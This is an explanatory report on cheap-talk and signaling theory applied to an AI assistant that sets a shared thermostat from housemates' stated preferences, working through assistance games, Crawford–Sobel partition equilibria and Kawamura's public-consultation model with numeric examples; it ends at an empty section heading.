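# Cheap talk and signaling when several people tell one assistant their preferences

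## Why one person has no reason to mislead an assistant, and several people do

In game theory, cheap talk is any message that the sender gives up nothing to send, that doesn't commit the sender to anything, and that nobody can check. Someone who tells a thermostat "I like it at 21 degrees" is using cheap talk. In signaling, the sender does have to give something up to send the message or perform an act in its place, and has to give up more to convey a falsehood, so other people have grounds to believe it. Economists built both theories with job applicants, negotiators and rival firms in mind. They also matter for AI assistants, because an assistant that decides something on people's behalf has to find out what they want, and the easiest way is usually to ask.

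How far an assistant can rely on people's answers depends on whether they share its goal. A person whose assistant serves only them does, but people with different wishes who share one assistant mostly don't. The running example is a shared house, where housemates tell one AI system (the shared assistant) what temperature they want between 16 and 24 °C, and it sets the heating for everybody. Temperatures run on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is 16 °C, 0.5 is 20 °C, and each step of 0.1 is 0.8 °C. A person's taste is the setting they like best, and only they know it. The first case is Ann, who lives alone.

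### One person, who teaches

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard model of an assistant that serves one person. The paper calls the model CIRL, but most people now call it an assistance game. A human and a robot play together. The human knows a parameter θ that determines how much reward each outcome brings, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. Both act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, the one that θ sets for the human. The human teaches and the robot learns without any separate reward for doing so, because a robot with a wrong idea of θ lowers the reward they share.

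In inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, a machine watches a person work and infers their goal, assuming the person is simply doing the job as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who wants the robot to succeed will sometimes break that assumption on purpose. In their example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

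Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. The human's best immediate work is two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 (own arithmetic, on the paper's numbers). A robot that assumes the human is simply doing the best immediate work learns only that θ is below 0.5. It does best to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, so giving up 0.02 at the start raises the total by about four.

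By the same comparison, making one of each is worthwhile when 51 is at least 92(1 − θ), so θ must be at least 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, at most 51/92 (about 0.554). These match the thresholds in the optimal solution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed. The robot has no reason to change its interpretation either, because one of each still implies a range of θ centred on 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a navigation task with 500 random reward settings, in which a simulated human either headed straight for the best spot or chose a route that would inform the robot. The informative routes gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and a better policy on every measure. Because the humans were simulated, the result is evidence about the incentive but not much evidence about what people do.

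The robot can also take into account that the human is teaching it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) modelled a "pedagogic" human, who chooses actions partly for what they reveal, and a "pragmatic" robot, which assumes she does so when it interprets them. In their cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. The salad needs spinach and the soup has none. When the human waits on the second turn, a robot that reads her actions literally learns too little to switch to soup. The pragmatic robot switches because it infers that someone who wanted salad, and knew the robot was watching, would have added spinach by now. With four possible recipes and a fairly consistent simulated human, the pragmatic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, against 46% for a literal robot paired with a human who ignored it.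 With a very erratic human, the rates were 29% and 24%, so the method needs a reasonably consistent human.

Some people object that a pragmatic robot, which counts on people to teach it, may go wrong with someone who isn't trying to. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot has a worse problem. Their block-building task has two possible target shapes. At one point, one shape requires a block at the side, while the other, an L, allows a block at the side or on top. Suppose a literal robot gives the L a probability of 70%. If the human places a side block, the robot raises the probability of the other shape from 30% to only 46%, so it finishes the L. It also finishes the L if she puts the block on top, so no move available to her can correct it. Their proofs cover a special class of games and they tested only this one small task,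 so it is still unclear how a pragmatic robot would do with a person who never thought about teaching.

### Honest talk and babbling

Ann can name a temperature instead of hinting at her preference. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) called this kind of talk "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The question is whether it can inform anyone.

Game theorists answer such questions by looking for an equilibrium, which is a way of reporting and a way of interpreting reports in which no one gains by changing their own part. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, gives three conditions for this. The sender, whatever she privately knows, sends a message whose consequence she likes best. The receiver responds to each message with the action that is best given what he now believes. His beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how the sender actually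 behaves.

Suppose Ann's preferred heating setting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she and the assistant each lose the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one she prefers. If she reports her preference truthfully and the assistant sets the heating to match, both lose nothing. Neither can do better, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

In another equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium, Ann names a random number and the assistant ignores her and sets 0.5 every day. Ann loses nothing by naming random numbers because the assistant ignores them, and the assistant can do no better than 0.5 because her numbers carry no information about her taste. The average loss is then the variance of her taste, 1/12 or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical miss of 2.3 °C (own arithmetic). Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium,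 even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Both sides would be better off with honesty, but neither can get there by changing only their own behavior.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think babbling between parties with a common interest and a common language is absurd, which seems right. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. When Ann lives alone, she has no reason to mislead the assistant about the temperature she prefers, because a false belief would only give her a cold house.

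Shared interests don't supply a shared language. Farrell and Rabin point out that an applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the employer knows the code. Fisac and colleagues make the same point with a robot that could read a blue button as a request for the red object. Building such a code by trial and error is hard for a human and a machine. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient learning method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Using an established code, such as degrees Celsius on a thermostat, avoids most of this difficulty.

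### Bob moves in

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested extending their game to a group with competing objectives, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues did so in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In their game, one assistant helps several people whose preferences differ and are unknown to it at the start. The assistant tries to maximize some combined measure of everyone's payoffs, most simply the sum, while each person cares only about their own. The game is therefore "no longer fully cooperative", and a person may get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences.

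The incentive to mislead arises because the best compromise may be nobody's favourite. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with the same main title, gives an example with two people and three options. One person values the options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the middle option wins although neither person would have picked it.

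Heating works the same way. If Ann prefers temperature a and Bob prefers b, the assistant aims for the temperature x that minimizes (x − a)² + (x − b)². Setting the derivative, 2(x − a) + 2(x − b), to zero gives x = (a + b)/2, the average. Unless the two agree, the average is too cold for one and too warm for the other.

Now suppose Ann wants 0.6 (20.8 °C) and Bob wants and reports 0.5 (20 °C). A literal assistant, meaning one that takes reports at face value and averages them, produces the following, depending on what Ann says (own arithmetic):

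| Ann's report | Setting | Ann's loss | Bob's loss | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true) | 0.55 (20.4 °C) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.7 (exaggerated) | 0.60 (20.8 °C) | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

By saying 0.7 Ann gets precisely what she wants. Her gain of 0.0025 costs Bob 0.0075.

Ann can gain by lying even if she knows only that Bob's report averages 0.5. If she reports r, the setting averages (r + 0.5)/2, and her expected loss is ((r + 0.5)/2 − 0.6)² plus a quarter of the variance of Bob's report. She can't change the second part, and the first is zero at r = 0.7. So her best report is the same as before, and the setting is 0.6 on average. But lying now removes only part of her expected loss, which falls from 0.0233 to 0.0208, about 11%, if Bob is honest and his taste is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A person who mildly dislikes lying might well not bother,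 and Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should. The gain from lying is larger for someone whose taste is further from 0.5.

Honest reports combined with averaging are therefore not an equilibrium. The assistant can't fix this by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 0.1, from Ann's report to correct for her exaggeration. Farrell and Rabin explain why with the example of Sally, a job applicant who would like her employer to overrate her ability a little. If the employer marks every claim down by some amount, Sally adds that amount to her claim. The employer then has to mark claims down further, and this continues without end as long as each message conveys an exact number. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that vaguer messages, which place the truth only within some interval, can be part of an equilibrium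 when exact ones can't. In the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences grow more similar.

Fickinger and colleagues see the same pull on a compromise in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the tweets it received. Pranksters sent it extremely racist messages, and within a day it was repeating such things. The parallel is loose, since the pranksters wanted a spectacle and weren't exaggerating milder preferences, but Ann also uses extreme inputs to shift a learned average.

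### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation in Bob's case used squared-error losses, as do later ones unless noted otherwise. This assumption makes a miss of 2 °C four times as bad as a miss of 1 °C, and too warm as bad as too cold. It also makes the average the best compromise. It doesn't fit a housemate who hardly notices any difference between 18 and 22 °C but can't sleep above 23 °C.

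It also gave Ann and Bob equal weight on a comparable scale, so that a loss of 0.01 to Ann counts as much as a loss of 0.01 to Bob. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues make the scales comparable by assuming that each person's rewards over all the options add up to one. A thermostat can't verify that Ann's and Bob's losses are comparable. If the assistant counted Ann double, the honest setting would be (2 × 0.6 + 0.5)/3, about 0.57, and asking them how much they care would only produce more cheap talk.

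Adding up losses is also a choice. An assistant could instead minimize the loss of whoever is worst off, a criterion that Fickinger and colleagues mention alongside the sum. For two people with squared losses, both criteria pick the midpoint. For three people with tastes of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the sum picks 0.4 and the worst-off criterion picks 0.5 (own arithmetic). Always giving Ann her favourite would be efficient, in the sense that no change helps one person without hurting another. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* that this holds for any outcome that gives one player their unique favourite action in every situation. Efficiency alone is therefore too weak a standard for a shared assistant, and this report uses the sum from here on.

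### Four questions to ask of a shared assistant

The right model depends on what each housemate knows. Ann may know Bob's taste exactly after living with him for a year, or she may know only roughly what people like. Crawford and Sobel's model applies almost unchanged if one person holds all the private information and everyone knows how that person's interests differ from the assistant's, but it needs changing if each housemate knows only their own taste.

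The favourite outcomes differ in three ways. Sally always wants her employer's estimate to be too high by the same small amount, whatever the truth is. Ann wants to push the setting up at 0.6 and down at 0.4, and has no reason to push it at 0.5. Other people want more whatever the truth is. In Farrell and Rabin's example, an applicant wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability, so cheap talk conveys nothing.

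The possible outcomes depend on whether the assistant has committed itself to a rule. In cheap talk, the receiver takes whatever action looks best after hearing the message, and the sender allows for that. Wolitzky points out that a receiver who can commit beforehand to a fixed rule for responding to each message can bring about more outcomes, because the action no longer has to look best at the time.

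Typing 0.7 into an app has no downside for Ann in itself. If she had to spend a day alone at whatever temperature she asked for before the assistant averaged anything, reporting 0.7 would make that day 0.8 °C too warm for her, and she would have to weigh that against what she would gain afterwards by exaggerating.

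## How much one informed person can convey when their interests differ from the assistant's

Ann works from home, so only she knows how cold the house gets during the day. The number t measures that cold, on a scale chosen so that t is also the setting she would like. At t = 0 the house is mild enough that she wants 16 °C, and at t = 1 it is so cold that she wants 24 °C. Bob feels the cold more than Ann does and always wants t + 2b, so the best compromise is again the midpoint, t + b. Everyone knows b, and everyone but Ann considers all values of t from 0 to 1 equally likely. On the coldest days t + b is slightly above 24 °C, which the thermostat can reach.

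This is Crawford and Sobel's model with the simplest numbers. Ann wants the house b cooler than the assistant does every day. The calculation would be different if she wanted it warmer than the assistant does on some days and cooler on others, or if Bob also knew t.

### Why "cold" is believable when 0.63 isn't

Let b be 0.1, so Ann's and Bob's favourite temperatures are 0.2 apart, or 1.6 °C. Exact numbers fail for the same reason as Sally's claims. If the assistant raises Ann's number to correct for her understating it, she will understate it by that much more.

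Now suppose Ann can say only "mild" or "cold", and the assistant takes "mild" to mean that t is below 0.7 and "cold" to mean that it is above. The average t is 0.35 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, so after adding 0.1 the assistant sets 0.45 (19.6 °C) or 0.95 (23.6 °C). When t is 0.8, "cold" leaves Ann 0.15 too warm and "mild" leaves her 0.35 too cool, so she truthfully says "cold". She would still like to understate t slightly, but her only possible lie is "mild", which would lower the setting too far.

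The dividing line has to be at 0.7. If the assistant drew it at 0.5, it would set 0.25 or 0.75, and Ann would prefer the lower setting whenever t was below 0.6. She would then say "mild" on some days that the assistant counted as cold, and it would misinterpret her.

### The length rule

With N messages, the range of t splits into N intervals with endpoints t₀ = 0, t₁, …, t_N = 1. When the assistant hears which interval t is in, its best guess is the midpoint, and it chooses the midpoint plus b. A Bayesian assistant is one that corrects for the sender's incentive in this way and then does what it thinks best.

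Just below a cut Ann picks the cooler setting and just above it the warmer one, so at the cut itself she must be indifferent. With squared losses, that puts the cut halfway between the two settings (the steps here mirror those in Wolitzky's lecture, where the sender wants more than the receiver does):

tᵢ = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + b + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 + b]

Multiplying by 4 gives 4tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + 2tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁ + 4b, and rearranging gives

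tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) − 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b shorter than the one below it. Ann is tempted to say "mild", so that report has to cover a wide range of days. A report of severe cold leads to more heating than she likes, so the assistant can interpret it more precisely.

It is enough to check that Ann doesn't want to switch at the cuts. If she prefers the warmer of two settings at some value of t, she also prefers it on every colder day, so she won't want to switch inside an interval either. For the same reason, the days on which she chooses a given setting form one unbroken range of t. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of their model has this form, called a partition equilibrium.

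The number of intervals, N, has a limit. If the shortest has length ℓ, the others have lengths ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on. Together they add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. Two messages need b below 1/4, three need b below 1/12, and four need b below 1/24. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026), a benchmark that puts language models in Ann's position, gives the maximum as ½√(1 + 2/b) − ½, rounded up, which is seven at b = 0.01.

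The number of settings the assistant can use in equilibrium is limited even without the uniform distribution and squared losses. Wolitzky's proof takes any two settings that the assistant uses. Ann is indifferent between them at some t, where both her favourite and the assistant's lie between the two. If those favourites are always more than some fixed distance apart, any two settings must be too, so only a limited number fit on the scale. The argument fails if the favourites coincide for some t.

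### How much survives

Within an interval of length ℓ the variance of t is ℓ²/12, and t falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The variance left after a message is therefore the sum of all the ℓ³/12. With lengths spaced 4b apart around their average of 1/N, the sum comes to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the variance that would remain if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the variance added because they are unequal. Before any message, the variance is 1/12. The surviving share is one minus the ratio of the variance after the message to the variance before it, which here equals one minus the sum of the cubed interval lengths. For b = 0.1, the lengths are 0.7 and 0.3, so the share is 1 − (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.63.

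The table converts three cases into degrees, using my own arithmetic. It shows the cuts as Ann's favourite setting on the day, and the typical miss is the distance from the best compromise, t + b.

| b | Ann and Bob differ by | Messages | Cuts | Settings | Surviving share | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 °C | 3 | 20.3 and 22.9 °C | 18.5, 22.0 or 23.9 °C | 81% | 1.0 °C |
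| 0.10 | 1.6 °C | 2 | 21.6 °C | 19.6 or 23.6 °C | 63% | 1.4 °C |
| 0.25 | 4 °C | 1 | none | 22.0 °C | 0% | 2.3 °C |

At 0.25 and above, only babbling is left, even though Ann and Bob still agree about a great deal. Both want more heat on colder days, and they are 4 °C apart on an 8 °C scale. But if a claim lowered the setting, Ann would make it on so many days that the assistant would learn nothing from it.

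By the formula, the share of information lost is never more than 4b. It equals 4b exactly at the values of b where the number of messages changes, and stays close to 4b when b is small (own arithmetic). So although even the smallest disagreement rules out exact reports, a small one loses little information. In the house, each degree of difference between Ann's favourite temperature and Bob's removes up to a quarter of the information.

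How much Ann can convey depends on the size of b relative to the assistant's uncertainty. Suppose an outdoor thermometer already shows that t is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b is 0.05. The uncertain range is 0.2 wide and b is a quarter of that, which is large enough that Ann can't add anything believable. The assistant is still better off with the thermometer, typically missing by about 0.5 °C, compared with 1.0 °C without it (own arithmetic).

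A fact is easier to report honestly when its possible values are far apart. If t can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, Ann can't understate it by less than ¼. At b = 0.1, a lie of that size would leave her 0.15 too cool, whereas the truth leaves her 0.1 too warm, so she tells the truth exactly. Wolitzky considers b = 3/16, where such a lie leaves the sender only 1/16 from her favourite outcome, and exact honesty fails. On this grid, exact honesty is possible only up to b = 1/8. Wolitzky adds that for any fixed b, exact honesty fails once the grid is fine enough. An assistant could reasonably believe Ann about whether the boiler is running and still discount what she says about how cold she feels.

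### Ann loses too

The lost information hurts Ann as well as the assistant. The assistant's guess is right on average, so the setting is on average b too warm for her, and her expected loss is b² plus the variance that remains after her message. Bob's expected loss is the same, because the setting is on average b too cool for him. With b = 0.1, each expects to lose 0.041 when Ann has two believable words and 0.093 under babbling. If the assistant knew t, each would lose 0.010 (own arithmetic).

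So before she knows what the day will be like, Ann would want to install an indoor thermometer that reports straight to the assistant. Once she knows t, on many days she would rather unplug it and send a number that suits her. The assistant knows this, so it discounts the numbers she types. She faces no penalty for any single lie, but she is worse off because she can't commit in advance to telling the truth.

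### Several ways of talking at once

The length rule allows every number of messages up to the maximum. With b = 0.05, there are equilibria with three intervals, two intervals (cut at 0.6) and one interval, and their surviving shares are 81%, 72% and 0% (own arithmetic). If the assistant distinguishes only "mild" and "cold", Ann gains nothing by using a third word, and if she uses only those two, the assistant has no third word to interpret.

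Crawford and Sobel's proof that each smaller number is possible contained mistakes. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and proves the theorem correctly.

Applied work usually assumes the equilibrium with the most messages, because both sides expect to do better in it before Ann learns t. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this compelling, because Ann already knows t when she speaks, and on some days she prefers babbling. With b = 0.05, the assistant always sets 0.55 under babbling, which is exactly what Ann wants when t is 0.55. With three messages, she would get 0.75 for that t. She prefers babbling whenever t is between 0.43 and 0.65, which is more than a fifth of all days (own arithmetic).

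### Reasons to expect the most informative one

Chen and colleagues proposed a condition called "no incentive to separate" (NITS). In their version, the sender wants more than the receiver does, so the condition applies to the lowest type. For Ann, it applies to the coldest day, t = 1, which she least wants the assistant to assume. An equilibrium satisfies the condition if, on that day, she does at least as well as she would if the assistant knew the truth.

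With b = 0.05, the assistant would set 1.05 if it knew that t was 1, which is 0.05 too warm for her. Babbling gives her 0.55 and two messages give her 0.85, both much worse. Three messages give her 0.983, which she prefers to 1.05, so only the three-message equilibrium satisfies NITS. For every b in the uniform, squared-error case, the equilibrium with the most messages is the only one that does.

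Chen and colleagues' plainest argument for using Ann's payoff on the coldest day to choose among equilibria supposes that she can sometimes prove the house is at least as cold as she says, for instance with a photo of frost on the inside of a window. Although her temptation is to claim that the house is milder than it is, in any equilibrium that fails NITS she would send the photo on the coldest day and upset it. An equilibrium that passes NITS survives. Proof in the other direction has a much bigger effect. If Ann could show that the house is no colder than she says, she would do so on the mildest day, then on the next mildest, and so on until she had revealed how cold the house was on every day.

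Their other arguments change the cheap-talk model slightly. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes everything literally. In another, lying has a small cost to the sender that rises the further she strays from the truth. As these chances or costs shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy NITS. Both changes are plausible among real housemates. But the proofs consider only equilibria in which Ann sends higher messages on colder days, and in the lying-cost version the assistant's responses must follow the same order. Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether NITS can fail without that restriction when lying has a small cost.

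In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) assume that messages have an agreed order, that everyone uses them in that order, and that any unused message is taken to come from the types between those that send its neighbours. Each side then repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's strategy. Under a regularity condition, which the uniform case meets, this process always ends at the equilibrium with the most messages.

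An app with two buttons and b = 0.1 illustrates this (own arithmetic). If Ann starts by pressing "mild" below 0.5 and "cold" above it, the assistant responds with settings of 0.35 and 0.85, and she moves her switch point to 0.6. The next rounds move it to 0.65 and 0.675, halving the distance to 0.7 each time. Babbling does not last either. If Ann presses "mild" every day, the assistant sets 0.6. It would take a press of "cold" to mean the coldest possible day and set 1.1. Ann then does better to press "cold" on days above 0.85, and her switch point starts moving down towards 0.7.

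Gordon and colleagues also found that a sender who wants more than the receiver does ends up using only the highest messages. Ann wants less, so she would end up using only the lowest. Given a ten-point slider for how cold the house is, she would settle on points 1 and 2, and the assistant would learn that 2 means very cold. A designer reading the logs could easily conclude that the winter was mild.

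### Where the case for it is weaker

The selection results rely on a shared order of messages and, in Gordon and colleagues' case, on a good deal of learning. They also show that when the regularity condition fails, the outcome can depend on where the process starts.

Farrell proposed a separate test in 1993, which goes wrong in a more interesting way. Suppose Ann says something the assistant has never heard from her, such as "today is one of the really cold ones, above 0.8". Her claim is credible if, were the assistant to believe it and respond accordingly, she would gain on exactly the days above 0.8. An equilibrium that leaves room for such a claim is not "neologism-proof".

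With b = 0.1, the test rules out babbling. If Ann says that t is above 0.8, the assistant would move from 0.6 to 1.0, which she prefers exactly when t is above 0.8. The two-message equilibrium also fails. Ann can say "today is really mild, below 0.37", and the assistant would set 0.28 instead of 0.45, which she prefers exactly when the claim is true (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues point out that in the uniform, squared-error case, no equilibrium passes the test when more than one exists.

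The test also doesn't account for what happens after the assistant accepts the new phrase. Plain "mild" then comes to mean between 0.37 and 0.7, and the assistant sets 0.63 when it hears it. Now Ann says "really mild" on every day up to about 0.46, so the phrase loses its original meaning. The new claim was credible only while the assistant interpreted the old words as before. That seems a good reason to use the test against babbling but distrust it as a general rule.

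Ann and the assistant could sometimes do better than the most informative equilibrium if their channel were noisy. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel that sometimes replaces a message with a random one, so the receiver can't tell an intended message from an error. In the uniform, squared-error case, a small enough amount of this noise allows a better equilibrium than Crawford and Sobel's best for almost every value of b. The idea goes back to an example by Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would not. For a shared assistant, the formula for N messages is still the more useful benchmark, because it requires only a few buttons whose meaning everyone understands.

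## Finding which reports can be believed when each person knows only their own taste

The length rule applies to a house where only Ann has something to report and everyone knows how far apart her taste and Bob's are. In most shared houses, each person knows their own taste and has only a rough idea of the others'. Whether Ann wants to push the setting up or down then depends on her taste, so the rule has to be derived again.

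The economics of public goods, which everyone in a group receives at the same level, provides a model for this case. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) considers a local authority that asks residents how much to spend on health care, and a teacher who asks students how fast to lecture. A shared thermostat is the same kind of good. There are n people, and each person's taste is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever the others' tastes are. Each sends the assistant one message without seeing the others' messages. As before, losses are squared distances and the assistant minimizes their sum. If n is 1, the person and the assistant want the same thing, so all the conflict comes from sharing.

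The assistant also hasn't committed to any rule. Kawamura (2007) defends this assumption in *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents*, an earlier version of the work, with the example of a local authority. The authority asks residents whether they agree with a vague proposal and settles the details after counting their answers. An AI system that chats with the housemates and then picks a temperature is in much the same position. Kawamura published a journal article on the same question, *A Model of Public Consultation*, in 2011.

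### How far a believed person would exaggerate

With squared losses, the assistant's best setting is the average of its estimates of everyone's taste. Suppose it believes every number it hears. If Ann reports r, her report counts for 1/n of the setting, and the other n − 1 reports average 0.5 as far as she knows. The setting is therefore, on average,

r/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ½.

As in the house of two, Ann can ignore the uncertainty that the others' reports add and compare only average settings. She wants the average setting to equal her taste, a, and solving for r gives

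r = ½ + n(a − ½).

She multiplies her taste's distance from the middle of the scale by n, the number of people in the house. If her taste is 0.6 and Bob is her only housemate, she reports 0.7, the same lie as before. With five housemates she would like to report 1.1, but the scale stops at 1, so she reports 1. Anyone whose taste is more than 1/(2n) from the middle reports one end of the scale. That is half of all people in a house of two and five sixths in a house of six (own arithmetic).

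Only a person whose taste is exactly 0.5 has no reason to lie. Full revelation is therefore impossible whenever n is 2 or more, which is Kawamura's first result. Dividing each report's distance from 0.5 by n wouldn't make exact numbers believable, for the same reason that marking down Sally's claims didn't.

The best lie gets bigger as the group grows, but the gain from it eventually shrinks. If everybody else is honest and Ann's taste is 0.6, her best lie cuts her expected loss by 0.0025 (11%) in a house of two, 0.0067 (36%) in a house of six and only 0.0008 in a hostel of a hundred (own arithmetic). In the hostel, her report hardly moves the setting, so a slight dislike of lying could easily outweigh the gain. Kawamura's model leaves out any such dislike, so his finding that communication gets worse as the group grows is most reliable for groups the size of a household or an office.

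### Two words that work in any house

Suppose the assistant offers only two buttons, "warmer" and "cooler", and takes the first to mean a taste above 0.5 and the second a taste below it. It then estimates a person's taste as 0.75 if they press "warmer" and 0.25 if they press "cooler". With two people in the house, Ann's "warmer" leads to a setting of 0.625 on average and her "cooler" to 0.375. If her taste is 0.51, 0.625 is still the closer of the two, so she tells the truth and presses "warmer". If her taste is 0.9, she would like to report a much stronger preference than "warmer", but the buttons don't let her.

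The same holds for any n, because the two buttons lead to average settings of ½ + 1/(4n) and ½ − 1/(4n), which are equally far from the middle, so a person with a taste above 0.5 is always closer to the higher one. Kawamura calls this communication robust, because exaggeration is the only source of distortion in the model and people cannot exaggerate with only two buttons.

Two buttons are also easy to learn to use. Suppose that at first people press "warmer" only when their taste is above 0.7. The assistant adjusts its estimates to 0.85 for people who press "warmer" and 0.35 for people who press the other button. In a house of two, Ann then does better pressing "warmer" whenever her taste is above 0.55. The next adjustment moves her dividing line to 0.5125. In a house of n people, each round divides the line's distance from 0.5 by 2n, which is 4 in a house of two and 12 in a house of six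 (own arithmetic). When only Ann had private information, the same kind of adjustment just halved the distance each round.

*Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, a summary of his work for general readers, gives the example of YouTube, which replaced its one-to-five-star ratings with "like" and "dislike". Kawamura also notes that reviews on five-star sites contain a disproportionate number of ones and fives, as one would expect from the model. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same pattern would appear if people with moderate opinions seldom wrote reviews.

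### More words, crowded around the middle

The assistant can believe more than two messages if it draws the dividing lines between intervals in the right places. As before, each message reveals the interval that contains a person's taste, and a person whose taste falls exactly on a dividing line must be indifferent between the messages on either side.

It is simplest to measure everything as a deviation from 0.5. Let the dividing lines be at deviations …, dᵢ₋₁, dᵢ, dᵢ₊₁, …, with the ends of the scale at −½ and ½. A message that places Ann between dᵢ₋₁ and dᵢ gives her an estimated deviation of (dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ)/2, and her estimate counts for 1/n of the setting. The person at dᵢ is indifferent when dᵢ is halfway between the two average settings:

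dᵢ = ½ × [(dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ)/(2n) + (dᵢ + dᵢ₊₁)/(2n)]

Multiplying by 4n gives 4n·dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + 2dᵢ + dᵢ₊₁, and so

dᵢ₊₁ = (4n − 2)dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁.

With n people, the next dividing line between reports equals 4n − 2 times the current one, minus the previous one. This is Kawamura's equation, rewritten in deviations from the midpoint. A choice between two possible reports satisfies it for every n, because with lines at −½, 0 and ½ both sides equal ½.

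With three buttons, the dividing lines must be at −c and c, where ½ = (4n − 2)c + c, so c = 1/(8n − 2) in a house of n people. In a house of two, c is 1/14. The middle button means "leave it", and an honest person presses it when their taste is between 19.4 and 20.6 °C (own arithmetic). In a house of six, it covers only 19.8 to 20.2 °C, because people with stronger wishes have more reason to pretend to be extreme.

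The equation also shows how the lengths of the intervals change. Subtracting dᵢ from both sides and rearranging gives

dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ = (dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁) + 4(n − 1)dᵢ.

On the warm side, each interval is longer than the neighboring interval closer to the middle by 4(n − 1) times the distance from the middle to the boundary between them. The cool side mirrors this. Near the middle the extra length is almost zero, so the intervals there can be as narrow as one likes, and there can be any number of them. The earlier limit on the number of messages doesn't apply, because someone whose taste is exactly 0.5 has no conflict of interest with the assistant.

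In the limit there are infinitely many intervals, narrowing towards 0.5 from both sides. To find them, suppose that each dividing line is a fixed fraction ρ of the distance from the middle of the line outside it. Putting this into the equation gives ρ + 1/ρ = 4n − 2, and the solution below 1 is

ρ = 2n − 1 − 2√(n(n − 1)).

The lines then lie at ½ ± ½ρ, ½ ± ½ρ², and so on. For two people ρ is 3 − 2√2, about 0.172, so the outermost lines are at 0.414 and 0.586 and the next at 0.485 and 0.515. For six people ρ is about 0.046, so the outermost lines are at 0.477 and 0.523 and the next at 0.499 and 0.501. These match the boundaries Kawamura plots.

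Ann and Bob have one word for any taste above 20.7 °C, one for 20.1 to 20.7 °C, and increasingly precise words for tastes closer to 20 °C. An assistant can believe Ann when she says she is almost happy with 20 °C. When she says she wants far more heat, it learns only that she wants at least 0.7 °C more.

A coarse message can mislead in a single case even though it is right on average. Suppose Ann's taste is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.5, so the best compromise is 0.55. Ann's true message places her between 0.586 and 1, so the assistant estimates her taste at 0.793. It learns Bob's taste almost exactly and sets the temperature to about 0.646, or 21.2 °C, which is warmer than even Ann wants (own arithmetic). She still had no better message, because she doesn't know Bob's taste and the next message down leads to 0.525 on average.

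Ann's dividing lines don't depend on how Bob talks. Whether he uses two words or forty, and even if his words carry no information, the assistant's estimate of his taste averages 0.5 from her point of view, so she faces the same choice. People in the same house can therefore use different vocabularies. This relies on each person speaking without knowing what the others have said or want.

Kawamura proved that before people learn their own tastes, everyone, including the assistant, expects to do better with more intervals. So the equilibrium with infinitely many intervals is the best of this family, and babbling is the worst.

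### How much of each taste survives

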